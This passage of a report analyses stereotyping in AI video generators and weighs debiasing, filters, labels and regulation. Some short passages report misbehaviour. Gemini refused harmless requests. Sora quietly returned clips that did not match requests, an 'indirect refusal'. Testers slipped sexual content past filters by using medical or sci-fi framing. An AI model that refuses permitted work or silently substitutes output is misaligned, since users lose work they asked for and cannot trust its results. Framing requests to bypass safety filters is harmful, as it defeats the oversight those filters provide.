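FairT2V's effect also depends on the encoder. When the researchers applied it to T5, another widely used encoder, the skew for CEOs and doctors was about the same as in the unmodified generator. They describe this as over-correction, but the score doesn't show which gender was more common, so the method may have had no effect.

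### Asking for unbiased output

People who use a closed product can't change its weights or its encoder, but they can add an instruction to the prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* by adding a sentence to their occupation and award prompts that asked Sora to ensure its output was "unbiased" and did not rely on stereotypes. They also tested a version that said "response" instead of "output".

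The instruction reduced the skew where the dominant group was over-represented. Without it, clips of the five jobs chosen as typically white were much closer to clips of white people than of Black people (average d = 0.93). With it, the scores for male-dominated and white-dominated jobs fell to between −0.2 and 0.2, which the researchers treat as neutral. Both versions of the instruction also reduced the gender skew for the awards, but only the one with the word "output" significantly reduced the racial skew. The one-word difference seems to have mattered, unless the measurements are noisy.

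The instruction shifted the results towards women and Black people in every set of clips. Clips of nurses and elementary school teachers already leaned female and became more so. The gender score for Nobel Peace Prize laureates also started slightly female (d = −0.10) and moved further that way, to −0.23 or −0.26. Janitors and postal workers became more associated with Black people.

The change for janitors and postal workers may not have made the clips less accurate. Sun and colleagues chose these jobs as stereotypically Black, but Black people make up only 18% of American janitors and 20% of postal workers, and most of the rest are white. Clips of the five jobs in this category leaned slightly towards white people before the researchers added the instruction (average d = 0.27) and towards Black people afterwards. The first part of that shift could have been a correction and the rest an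 overshoot. If half the janitors were now Black, for example, that would be nearly three times the real share, but the proportion can't be calculated from the scores. The paper is also inconsistent about how many jobs got worse, giving two in the abstract and all five in the discussion.

The instruction to be "unbiased" probably fails because it doesn't set a target. Sora makes each clip separately, so it can't balance a clip against earlier ones. If it responds by showing a woman or a Black person more often, the results improve for engineers but get worse for nurses. Assigning a gender at random to each prompt avoids this problem.

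### Gemini and historical accuracy

The best-known failure of this kind of mitigation came in February 2024. When users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical figures, it produced images of people of colour as America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

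The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google began to restore pictures of people that August with a new image model, at first only for paying customers. It continued to block photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and of children.

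Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem in two other image generators. They compiled 756 records of the races or genders of groups that took part in historical events, then asked for pictures of each group with and without a request for diversity. They found that requesting diversity reduced factual accuracy by an average of 11%.

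When prompts asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, for diverse racial groups, its historical accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.6%, measured as the share of seven racial groups that the picture correctly included or left out. When a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added the relevant facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than without any request for diversity. So a developer can have a varied default and still get history mostly right, at least for well-documented events. The diversity request caused only about a fifth of the errors, since DALL-E 3 was already wrong for about 35% of the groups without it.

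Developers have since become wary of over-correction. In its *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI promises to reduce biased output but adds that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said it was researching changes to its training data and to users' prompts, but declined to give details. Neither the 2024 card nor OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) includes a test of who appears when the prompt doesn't specify. Google did disclose Veo 3's skew towards lighter skin and reported the finding to its model and product teams. Veo 3.1 Lite, a newer generator, is built on Veo 3 (Google DeepMind, 2026), so it may have inherited the skew.

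### Which mix do people want?

A developer who can control the mix of people in generated images still has to decide what it should be. In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked 525 American adults how an image generator should represent men and women in different professions, and each participant had to pick one option.

| Preferred output | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Matches real proportions | 44% |
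| Equal numbers of men and women | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| More women than men, to reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerates real differences | 1.3% |

Real proportions were the most popular choice, but most people chose another option. The fourth option, which the researchers call counter-stereotypic, may have done badly partly because of its wording. It proposed more women than men in general, whereas counter-stereotypic output would also include more male nurses.

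Women's preferences also depended on what they had just seen. Those who had seen only pictures of objects mostly preferred real proportions, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures mostly preferred equal numbers. Men preferred real proportions whatever they had seen. The survey is therefore a weak basis for a permanent policy. It also doesn't cover race, video or other countries.

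Equal shares can hide real inequality, a drawback the survey didn't mention. If half the pilots in generated clips were women, someone who knew little about aviation could conclude that the profession had no problem recruiting women. A teacher who wanted a realistic clip for a lesson on discrimination would have to know the true figure and ask for it. Matching real proportions avoids these problems but requires data for every job and country.

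A hidden correction may also reduce users' trust in the developer. The reaction to Gemini suggests that people object strongly when a product changes their request without telling them, though we can't tell from one scandal how long the damage lasts. A visible setting for the demographic mix would reduce this risk, and SDXL-Inc shows that it is technically possible. But people who get the default output are those who haven't specified anything, and many of them probably wouldn't use the setting either.

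### Refusing requests

Changing the default does not stop users who ask for a demeaning clip. Developers try to block such clips with filters that check the prompt, the finished video or both. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts written to get around them. In the extremism and hate category, the filters blocked 96.82% of the unsafe videos and let through 99.11% of the harmless ones.

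Even at these rates, most blocked videos could be harmless. If one request in a thousand were hateful, then out of a million requests the filters would block 968 of the 1,000 hateful videos and about 8,900 harmless ones, so nine in ten blocked videos would be harmless. The real proportion is probably lower, because everyday requests are easier to judge than OpenAI's test prompts. But the people most likely to be blocked wrongly are those whose harmless requests resemble hateful ones, such as a satirist mocking a racist politician, a history teacher explaining Nazi propaganda or a victim of abuse re-enacting what happened.

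Before launching the first Sora, OpenAI concluded from trials with artists that a storytelling tool needed more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than a general-purpose product like ChatGPT. It concedes in the system card that preventing every clip that might be harmful in some context is neither practical nor advisable. But a filter that makes allowances for context also gives people a way to disguise a request. Testers found that they could get sexual content past the filters by using a medical or science-fiction setting, until OpenAI added further protections.

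High scores for blocking hateful content are also weak evidence that a generator blocks stereotypes. Sora produced the clips of invented food-benefit recipients within weeks of the Sora 2 card's release, and many contained no slur or threat for a filter to find. The "weather control" video that the Anti-Defamation League obtained from four generators is offensive only to someone who knows the conspiracy theory behind it.

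Filters can make mistakes more often with some groups than with others. The first Sora rejected requests to animate pictures of people who looked under 18. OpenAI acknowledges research suggesting that age-estimation software can underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. If Sora's filter did so, it would wrongly reject adults from those groups more often, making them less visible.

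Some refusals are hard to recognise. Futurism reports that when WIRED asked Sora for "a fat person running", seven of the ten clips showed someone who was obviously not fat. One researcher called this an "indirect refusal" and suggested that strict moderation or gaps in the training data could be responsible. Whatever the cause, the user got a clip that didn't match the request and no message explaining why.

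### Labels

A label is meant to change what viewers conclude from a clip without altering the clip itself. That can only help if the harm depends on viewers thinking the footage is real. The best recent evidence comes from research on politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands.

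Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a fabricated one. In the fabricated speeches, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to express extreme anti-immigrant views. Participants found the fabricated speeches much less believable than the real ones, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. General advice on spotting false news had almost no effect.

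The experiment didn't test labels, and its results can't be applied directly to stereotypes. The fake speeches contained surprising information about one well-known person, while a stereotyped clip shows an unnamed person behaving as many viewers already expect, and viewers would have to generalise from that person to a whole group. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters and small among people who already disliked them, so by analogy a demeaning clip might have the least effect on people who already accept the stereotype. The damage had also largely faded by the end of the week, and the Pelosi video didn't win support for the riot.

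The finding that knowing a clip is fake doesn't cancel its effect probably does carry over. AlDahoul and colleagues found no clear effect of labels in their experiments, which supports this. A label is also no comfort to someone whose group a clip mocks, because the insult doesn't depend on the footage being real.

Labels make most sense for fabricated news-like clips, but they can fail even there. The food-benefits videos fooled Fox News although at least one of the accounts behind them had disclosed its use of AI. Labels can also be left off. OpenAI let paying customers download clips from the first Sora without a visible watermark because artists had said the watermark got in the way of their work. The files still carried a hidden record of their origin, but viewers are told about it only if a platform reads the record and displays a notice.

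### Limits on distribution

Platforms can also allow a clip but show it to fewer people. OpenAI applied stricter standards to Sora 2's public feed than to the clips people made for themselves. This restricts users less than refusing to generate the clip, since a satirist can still make it and send it to friends. The Sora 2 card doesn't report how much the stricter standards reduced what users saw, and the feed's rules didn't apply once someone posted a clip elsewhere, as happened with the food-benefits videos on TikTok.

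Timing largely determines how much exposure a platform can prevent. If a clip gets 90% of its views in the first two days, removing it on the third prevents at most 10% of them. In CyberWell's sample of antisemitic posts, removal often came too late. Holding back every fast-spreading clip until someone has reviewed it would prevent more exposure, but would also delay harmless news and jokes.

None of this helps with skewed default output, because no single clip of a male pilot breaks a rule. A platform could try to balance the mix of people it recommends in each role, but it would have to classify everyone on screen by apparent race and gender, including real people in videos made without AI.

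## Which portrayals should be mitigated first, and at what threshold?

Developers and platforms have to decide which stereotyped portrayals to mitigate before anyone knows how much harm those portrayals do. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree because they differ on what justifies acting and who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Four positions

The main problem with mitigating only portrayals that have demonstrated effects is that the evidence may be impossible to get. Very small effects take enormous samples to detect, promotions lost to stereotyping go unrecorded, and platforms keep most viewing data to themselves. Meanwhile, any undetected harm falls on the people depicted. Some people still favor this threshold because every mitigation has drawbacks and many alarms about media have turned out to be exaggerated. Their best example is violent video games,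 whose apparent effect on aggression shrank in better-controlled research.

Others hold that a demeaning clip wrongs the people it mocks, whatever its effect on viewers. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that members of vulnerable minorities need assurance that society will treat them as equals, and that public displays of contempt undermine that assurance. If so, there is no need to wait for experimental evidence before acting. But people disagree about which portrayals are demeaning, and measurement can't settle that. CAP, one of the bodies that write Britain's advertising rules, reports that the country's advertising regulator cleared a beer advertisement that joked about men avoiding commitment, calling it self-aware parody, but ruled against a dating site's comic scene of young women chasing an older man. At a company whose generator is used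 worldwide, a few employees would make such judgements for all its users.

The case for acting early is that waiting makes correction harder. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Synthetic clips can also end up in the training data of later generators, so a skew may outlast the product that created it. However, default output is unusually easy to correct later, because adding a couple of words to the prompt can remove much of the skew. Waiting a year for a good trial would mean another year of skewed clips, but developers could still change the default afterwards.

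A fourth group would leave output accurate and neutral. They argue that a company shouldn't use its product to show people how society ought to look, least of all by secretly changing users' requests, as Google did with Gemini. But existing output is often neither accurate nor neutral. Sora exaggerated men's share of doctors, for example, so making its output accurate requires a correction, and prompts such as "a person baking cookies" have no accurate answer.

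Truong and colleagues propose a framework that helps clarify this disagreement. They call a system fair if people who are alike in "morally decisive" factors face the same distribution of harms and benefits, whatever their "morally arbitrary" traits. Applying this definition to pictures of CEOs requires deciding whether men's real share of the job is a morally decisive factor. A developer that matches workforce statistics is in effect treating it as one.

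### The British advertising rule

Advertising regulators have already faced this choice. Since 14 June 2019, a British rule has barred advertisements from including gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread ...". The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) and its broadcasting counterpart (BCAP) wrote the rule, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces it.

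The ASA began its review of the evidence in April 2016, after an advertisement with the slogan "beach body ready" had drawn 380 complaints. It searched the academic literature, held seminars with interested groups and commissioned discussions with members of the public. Its summary, *Depictions, Perceptions and Harm*, concludes that the evidence justified tougher standards. It reports that 24 of the 28 countries examined already restricted gender stereotypes in advertising.

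In its full review, the ASA was more candid about the limits of this evidence. The literature analysis consisted mainly of online keyword searches. Many of the studies used specific samples, so their results might not apply to other people, and the literature "does not confirm the extent to which advertising can influence viewers". Participants in the public discussions believed that frequent exposure to advertising affected them, but the discussions did not measure its effects.

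CAP and BCAP adopted the rule on the basis of probable, indirect harm. In their *Regulatory Statement* (2018), they acknowledged that advertising is only one of many influences on unequal outcomes, but considered a targeted restriction proportionate. They rejected quotas for who appears in advertisements. They declined to bar advertisements that show only boys or only girls playing with a toy, because they did not consider these inherently harmful.

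The committees were more cautious about extending the idea beyond gender. In 2021 they consulted on a general rule against harm, with particular regard to groups protected by equality law, and received six responses. CAP and BCAP's *Regulatory statement* says that existing rules are adequate, and that the committees will issue further guidance for particular groups if they see "robust evidence of real-world harm" caused by advertising. That is a higher standard than the gender review met. Racist advertisements can still break the general rules on offence.

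Two early rulings show what "likely to cause harm" means in practice. A Volkswagen commercial, broadcast on the day the rule took effect, showed a man and a woman in a tent on a cliff face, two male astronauts, a male para-athlete, and a woman sitting beside a pram. Volkswagen said the theme was adapting to change and the woman in the tent was a climber too. The ASA replied that she was asleep and that many viewers wouldn't notice her. It upheld three complaints because the commercial contrasted adventurous men with passive or caring women.

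A Philadelphia cheese commercial featured two new fathers so distracted by their lunch that their babies were carried off on a restaurant conveyor belt. The makers said they had chosen fathers to avoid the stereotype of mothers doing all the childcare. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority still upheld the complaints. It found that humour didn't excuse the stereotype because the joke depended on it.

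In both cases the ASA interpreted the commercial's message and did not measure its effect on viewers. That approach can work for a single advertisement, but it would miss skewed default output, such as a hundred clips of male CEOs, because each clip could pass on its own. People consulted for the 2017 review repeatedly raised the cumulative effect of advertisements that are harmless individually, yet the ASA applies the rule to one advertisement at a time.

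### Law and company policy in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats synthetic video mainly as a disclosure issue. Since 2 August 2026, businesses that use AI to make authentic-looking content have had to label it (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties in July. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the guidelines are not binding, and a "deep fake" must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appear authentic.

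The word "existing" probably doesn't exclude an invented benefit cheat, because the final guidelines include subjects that "can plausibly exist", according to *Projects & Resources*, a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, read the earlier draft as covering realistic but fictitious people and generally excluding clearly unrealistic scenes. Reed Smith points out that the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A realistic clip of a fictional woman selling food stamps would therefore probably need a label, while a racist cartoon with talking animals probably would not. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so many of the people who post such clips have no duty to label them.

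Satire that meets the definition of a deep fake still needs disclosure, though Covington describes the duty as lighter for artistic works. These rules do not restrict stereotyped portrayals that are correctly labelled.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to respond to reports of illegal content, which in the EU includes public incitement to hatred. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to human dignity and non-discrimination. That duty could cover a feed full of demeaning clips, but the law sets no number of clips or views at which a platform must act.

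In the United States, the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" discourages some mitigation. It requires federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking and ideologically neutral language models, and it criticises an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. The order covers government purchases of language models, so it doesn't restrict what private users or video developers may make. It also lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing how they instruct a model, which suggests that a visible demographic setting would be safer than a hidden correction.

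Developers' policies focus on content that users request. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bars content that facilitates hatred but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. OpenAI filtered Sora 2 for extremist and hateful content. Neither Sora 2's system card nor Veo 3's model card sets a level of default skew that would delay a release.

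Interviews help explain why audits rarely lead to thresholds. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models. One said that after a test produces a number, you have to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Several gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that two of the 12 saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harm than other kinds. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and none was specifically about video. If companies measure mainly the harms they can already fix, their measurements are a poor guide to which harms matter most.

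### A decision rule

A threshold should depend on how severe the harm would be, how many people are exposed, how strong the evidence is, and what a mistake would cost. These can be combined in a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a portrayal does the suspected harm. Let L be the net benefit of acting if it does, which grows with the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the share of the harm that the response would prevent. Let C be the cost of acting if the portrayal is in fact harmless. Acting is better on average when:

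p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

| Benefit if the harm is real (L), relative to the cost of a mistake (C) | Probability of harm needed to act |
|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One ninth as large | 90% |

The same weak evidence can therefore justify a response with minor downsides but not one with serious downsides. The four positions differ over parts of this rule. People who insist on demonstrated effects require a high p in every case, even when acting mistakenly would do almost no harm. Those who object to demeaning portrayals count the portrayal itself as a wrong in L, whether or not it affects viewers. Advocates of early action think L is larger because harm is difficult to undo, and advocates of neutral output think C is larger because corrections impose a view.

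A weakness of the rule is that its users have to judge how much an insult matters relative to a wrongly blocked joke, since the two have no common unit. A company may be tempted to choose weights that favour doing nothing, though publishing a trigger in advance makes that harder. The numerical triggers in the three cases below are starting values for testing, because no research has established the right ones.

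### Default skew in clips of chief executives

The harm to each viewer is small. Most people already think of chief executives as men, so another image of a male CEO changes little, although a girl who never sees a woman in the role may be affected differently. A very large number of people could see these images, but nobody has measured how many do. There is fairly good evidence that pictures change people's estimates of who does a job, but only weak evidence that this leads to discrimination. A mistaken correction would also do little harm, provided it aims for a realistic share of women and users know about it.

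Whether a portrayal counts as skewed depends on the reference distribution. Men made up 89% of the CEOs in Kapwing's clips. This closely matches the 500 largest American companies, where about 11% of chief executives are women. But it heavily overrepresents men compared with American workforce statistics, which include the heads of small organisations and in which women are roughly 30% of chief executives. The workforce figure is the better standard for a prompt that doesn't mention a large company, at least for American users.

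A reasonable trigger for mitigation is a difference of more than 10 percentage points from the reference figure, after allowing for chance. For each new version of a generator, the developer would make 400 clips, each showing one person, from ordinary prompts that don't specify gender. If the reference figure is 30%, the trigger is met when the whole 95% interval for women's share is below 20%, which means 64 women or fewer. The same test should apply to a generator that shows too many women.

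The response would be to choose the gender at random for each prompt that doesn't specify one, with probabilities that match the reference figure. Prompts about real people and historical events would be exempt, and users could change the mix through a visible setting. This doesn't justify delaying a release.

A month-long trial could change the priority. If skewed clips still affected viewers' hiring choices weeks later, developers should allow a smaller gap, such as 5 points, and test more occupations. If the trial ruled out any effect large enough to matter, or viewing records showed that people hardly ever see such clips, developers could run the audit only occasionally. People who want accurate output for its own sake would still have reason to object to skewed clips.

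### A fabricated news-like clip of a minority committing fraud

A realistic clip of an invented benefit cheat gives viewers false evidence about a group. How much harm it does depends on the circumstances, because hostile media seem to do most harm where prejudice is already common, and organised groups can turn hostility into violence. Such a clip can reach millions of people within days. No study has measured how the food-benefits videos affected attitudes, but fabricated speeches have damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who doubted them, so some effect is plausible, though by no means certain.

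The harm a mistake does depends on the response. An unnecessary label on a synthetic clip does little damage, but calling genuine footage fake could discredit a real witness. Platforms therefore need evidence that a clip is synthetic before saying so, such as the uploader's disclosure, a marker in the file, or a detector's result confirmed by a person. Markers should become more common, although uploaders can still remove some of them. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that generators on the EU market before August 2026 have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 December.

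The trigger would cover any clip that looks like a record of a real event and attributes a crime to someone presented as a member of a minority, if there is good evidence that the clip is synthetic. When such a clip reaches 10,000 views, the platform would stop recommending it and have someone review it within two hours. Speed matters because a clip whose views double every two hours would go from 10,000 to a million in about 13 hours. If the reviewer confirms that the clip meets these conditions, the platform would put a label on the picture itself, keep the clip out of recommendations and notify people who have already watched it. During a riot, or when users are calling for attacks on the group, the review should start at 1,000 views, and the platform should remove clips that could provoke violence.

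Platforms could test this response by showing the label to a random subset of viewers, then asking all viewers how common they think such fraud is. If the label kept the clip from changing viewers' estimates, it would be enough on its own in ordinary conditions, and platforms could go back to recommending the clip. If labelled clips still raised the estimates, platforms would have good reason to limit distribution earlier. If even unlabelled clips had no meaningful effect, the review could wait until 100,000 views, except during unrest.

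### A requested demeaning caricature

Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of Jewish people scrambling after coins. Nobody will mistake it for news, so labelling it as synthetic would achieve little. The evidence that such clips change viewers' attitudes is thin, and so is the evidence on how much distress they cause. But the cartoon is recognisably an insult, and anyone who thinks insults can wrong people has a reason to refuse the request even if an experiment found no harm.

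The main harm of a mistake is blocking someone with a good reason for the request, such as a teacher explaining Nazi propaganda. If one request in a thousand were hateful, a filter would have to let through about 99.9% of harmless requests for at least half its blocks to be correct. OpenAI reported that Sora 2 let through 99.11%.

A generator could automatically refuse when a request or clip combines a protected group with a slur, a comparison to animals or an established hateful theme, such as the stereotype of Jewish greed. Reviewers, who should include members of the groups concerned, would regularly check a random sample of blocked requests. If they judged fewer than half of those in a category to be demeaning, the developer would stop automatic refusals for that category and ask users to explain their purpose instead. Clips that users justify this way could stay off the public feed.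 Platforms would need a separate rule for caricatures made elsewhere, such as removing a clip when two out of three reviewers agree that it demeans a group and has no satirical or educational purpose.

New evidence could change these rules. If an experiment showed that popular caricatures lead to more abuse of the people they mock, platforms should review them at lower view counts and perhaps hide their like counts. Evidence that the filter often blocks people who are criticising prejudice would justify refusing a narrower range of requests. A finding that the clips don't change attitudes would weaken the case for urgent action, but not the argument that the clips are insulting.

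### How the priorities change

The table ranks the three cases under each position, and then by the decision rule with some weight given to insult.

| Position | Highest priority | Middle | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on demonstrated effects | Fabricated clip | Default skew | Caricature |
| Act on demeaning portrayals | Caricature | Fabricated clip | Default skew |
| Act early | Default skew | Fabricated clip | Caricature |
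| Keep output accurate and neutral | Fabricated clip | Default skew | Caricature |
| Decision rule | Fabricated clip | Caricature | Default skew |

The fabricated clip ranks first or second in every row, so people with very different principles could agree to deal with it early. The rankings of the caricature and default skew depend more on which principle is applied. Someone with a strict standard of proof might act on none of the three, because nobody has directly shown that any of them changes how viewers treat people. If reported distress counts as a demonstrated effect, the caricature could move above default skew in the first row. For people who want accurate output, default skew matters only when it exaggerates reality.

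### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Sexual deepfakes and scams usually deserve priority over all three cases because they have identifiable victims. A fake sexual video of a real woman violates her privacy even if only one person sees it, and a scam victim can say how much money is missing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. In the decision rule, p is close to 1 once someone has confirmed the facts, so even a response with serious downsides is easy to justify.

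The law already reflects this difference. The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June (*AI Act*, 2026), and it applies from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content of identifiable people without their consent. It is the newest of the nine prohibited practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which does not list stereotyped portrayal. According to Jarovsky, breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark synthetic output. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from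 the victim.

One credible report can therefore be enough to trigger mitigation of these harms, regardless of the number of views. A single report is rarely enough for stereotyped portrayals, because the person on screen may not exist and the possible harm is spread across a whole group. The total harm may still be large, but it is harder to establish, and the right response is less certain.

The order matters most when the same staff handle different harms. Moderators who review a caricature can't spend that time on a sexual deepfake, so a platform with a backlog should normally take the deepfake first. A fabricated clip that could start a riot within hours is an exception, because people could die during the delay. Fixing default skew takes little time away from these cases, because that work falls to the engineers who build the generator rather than the moderators who review reports.
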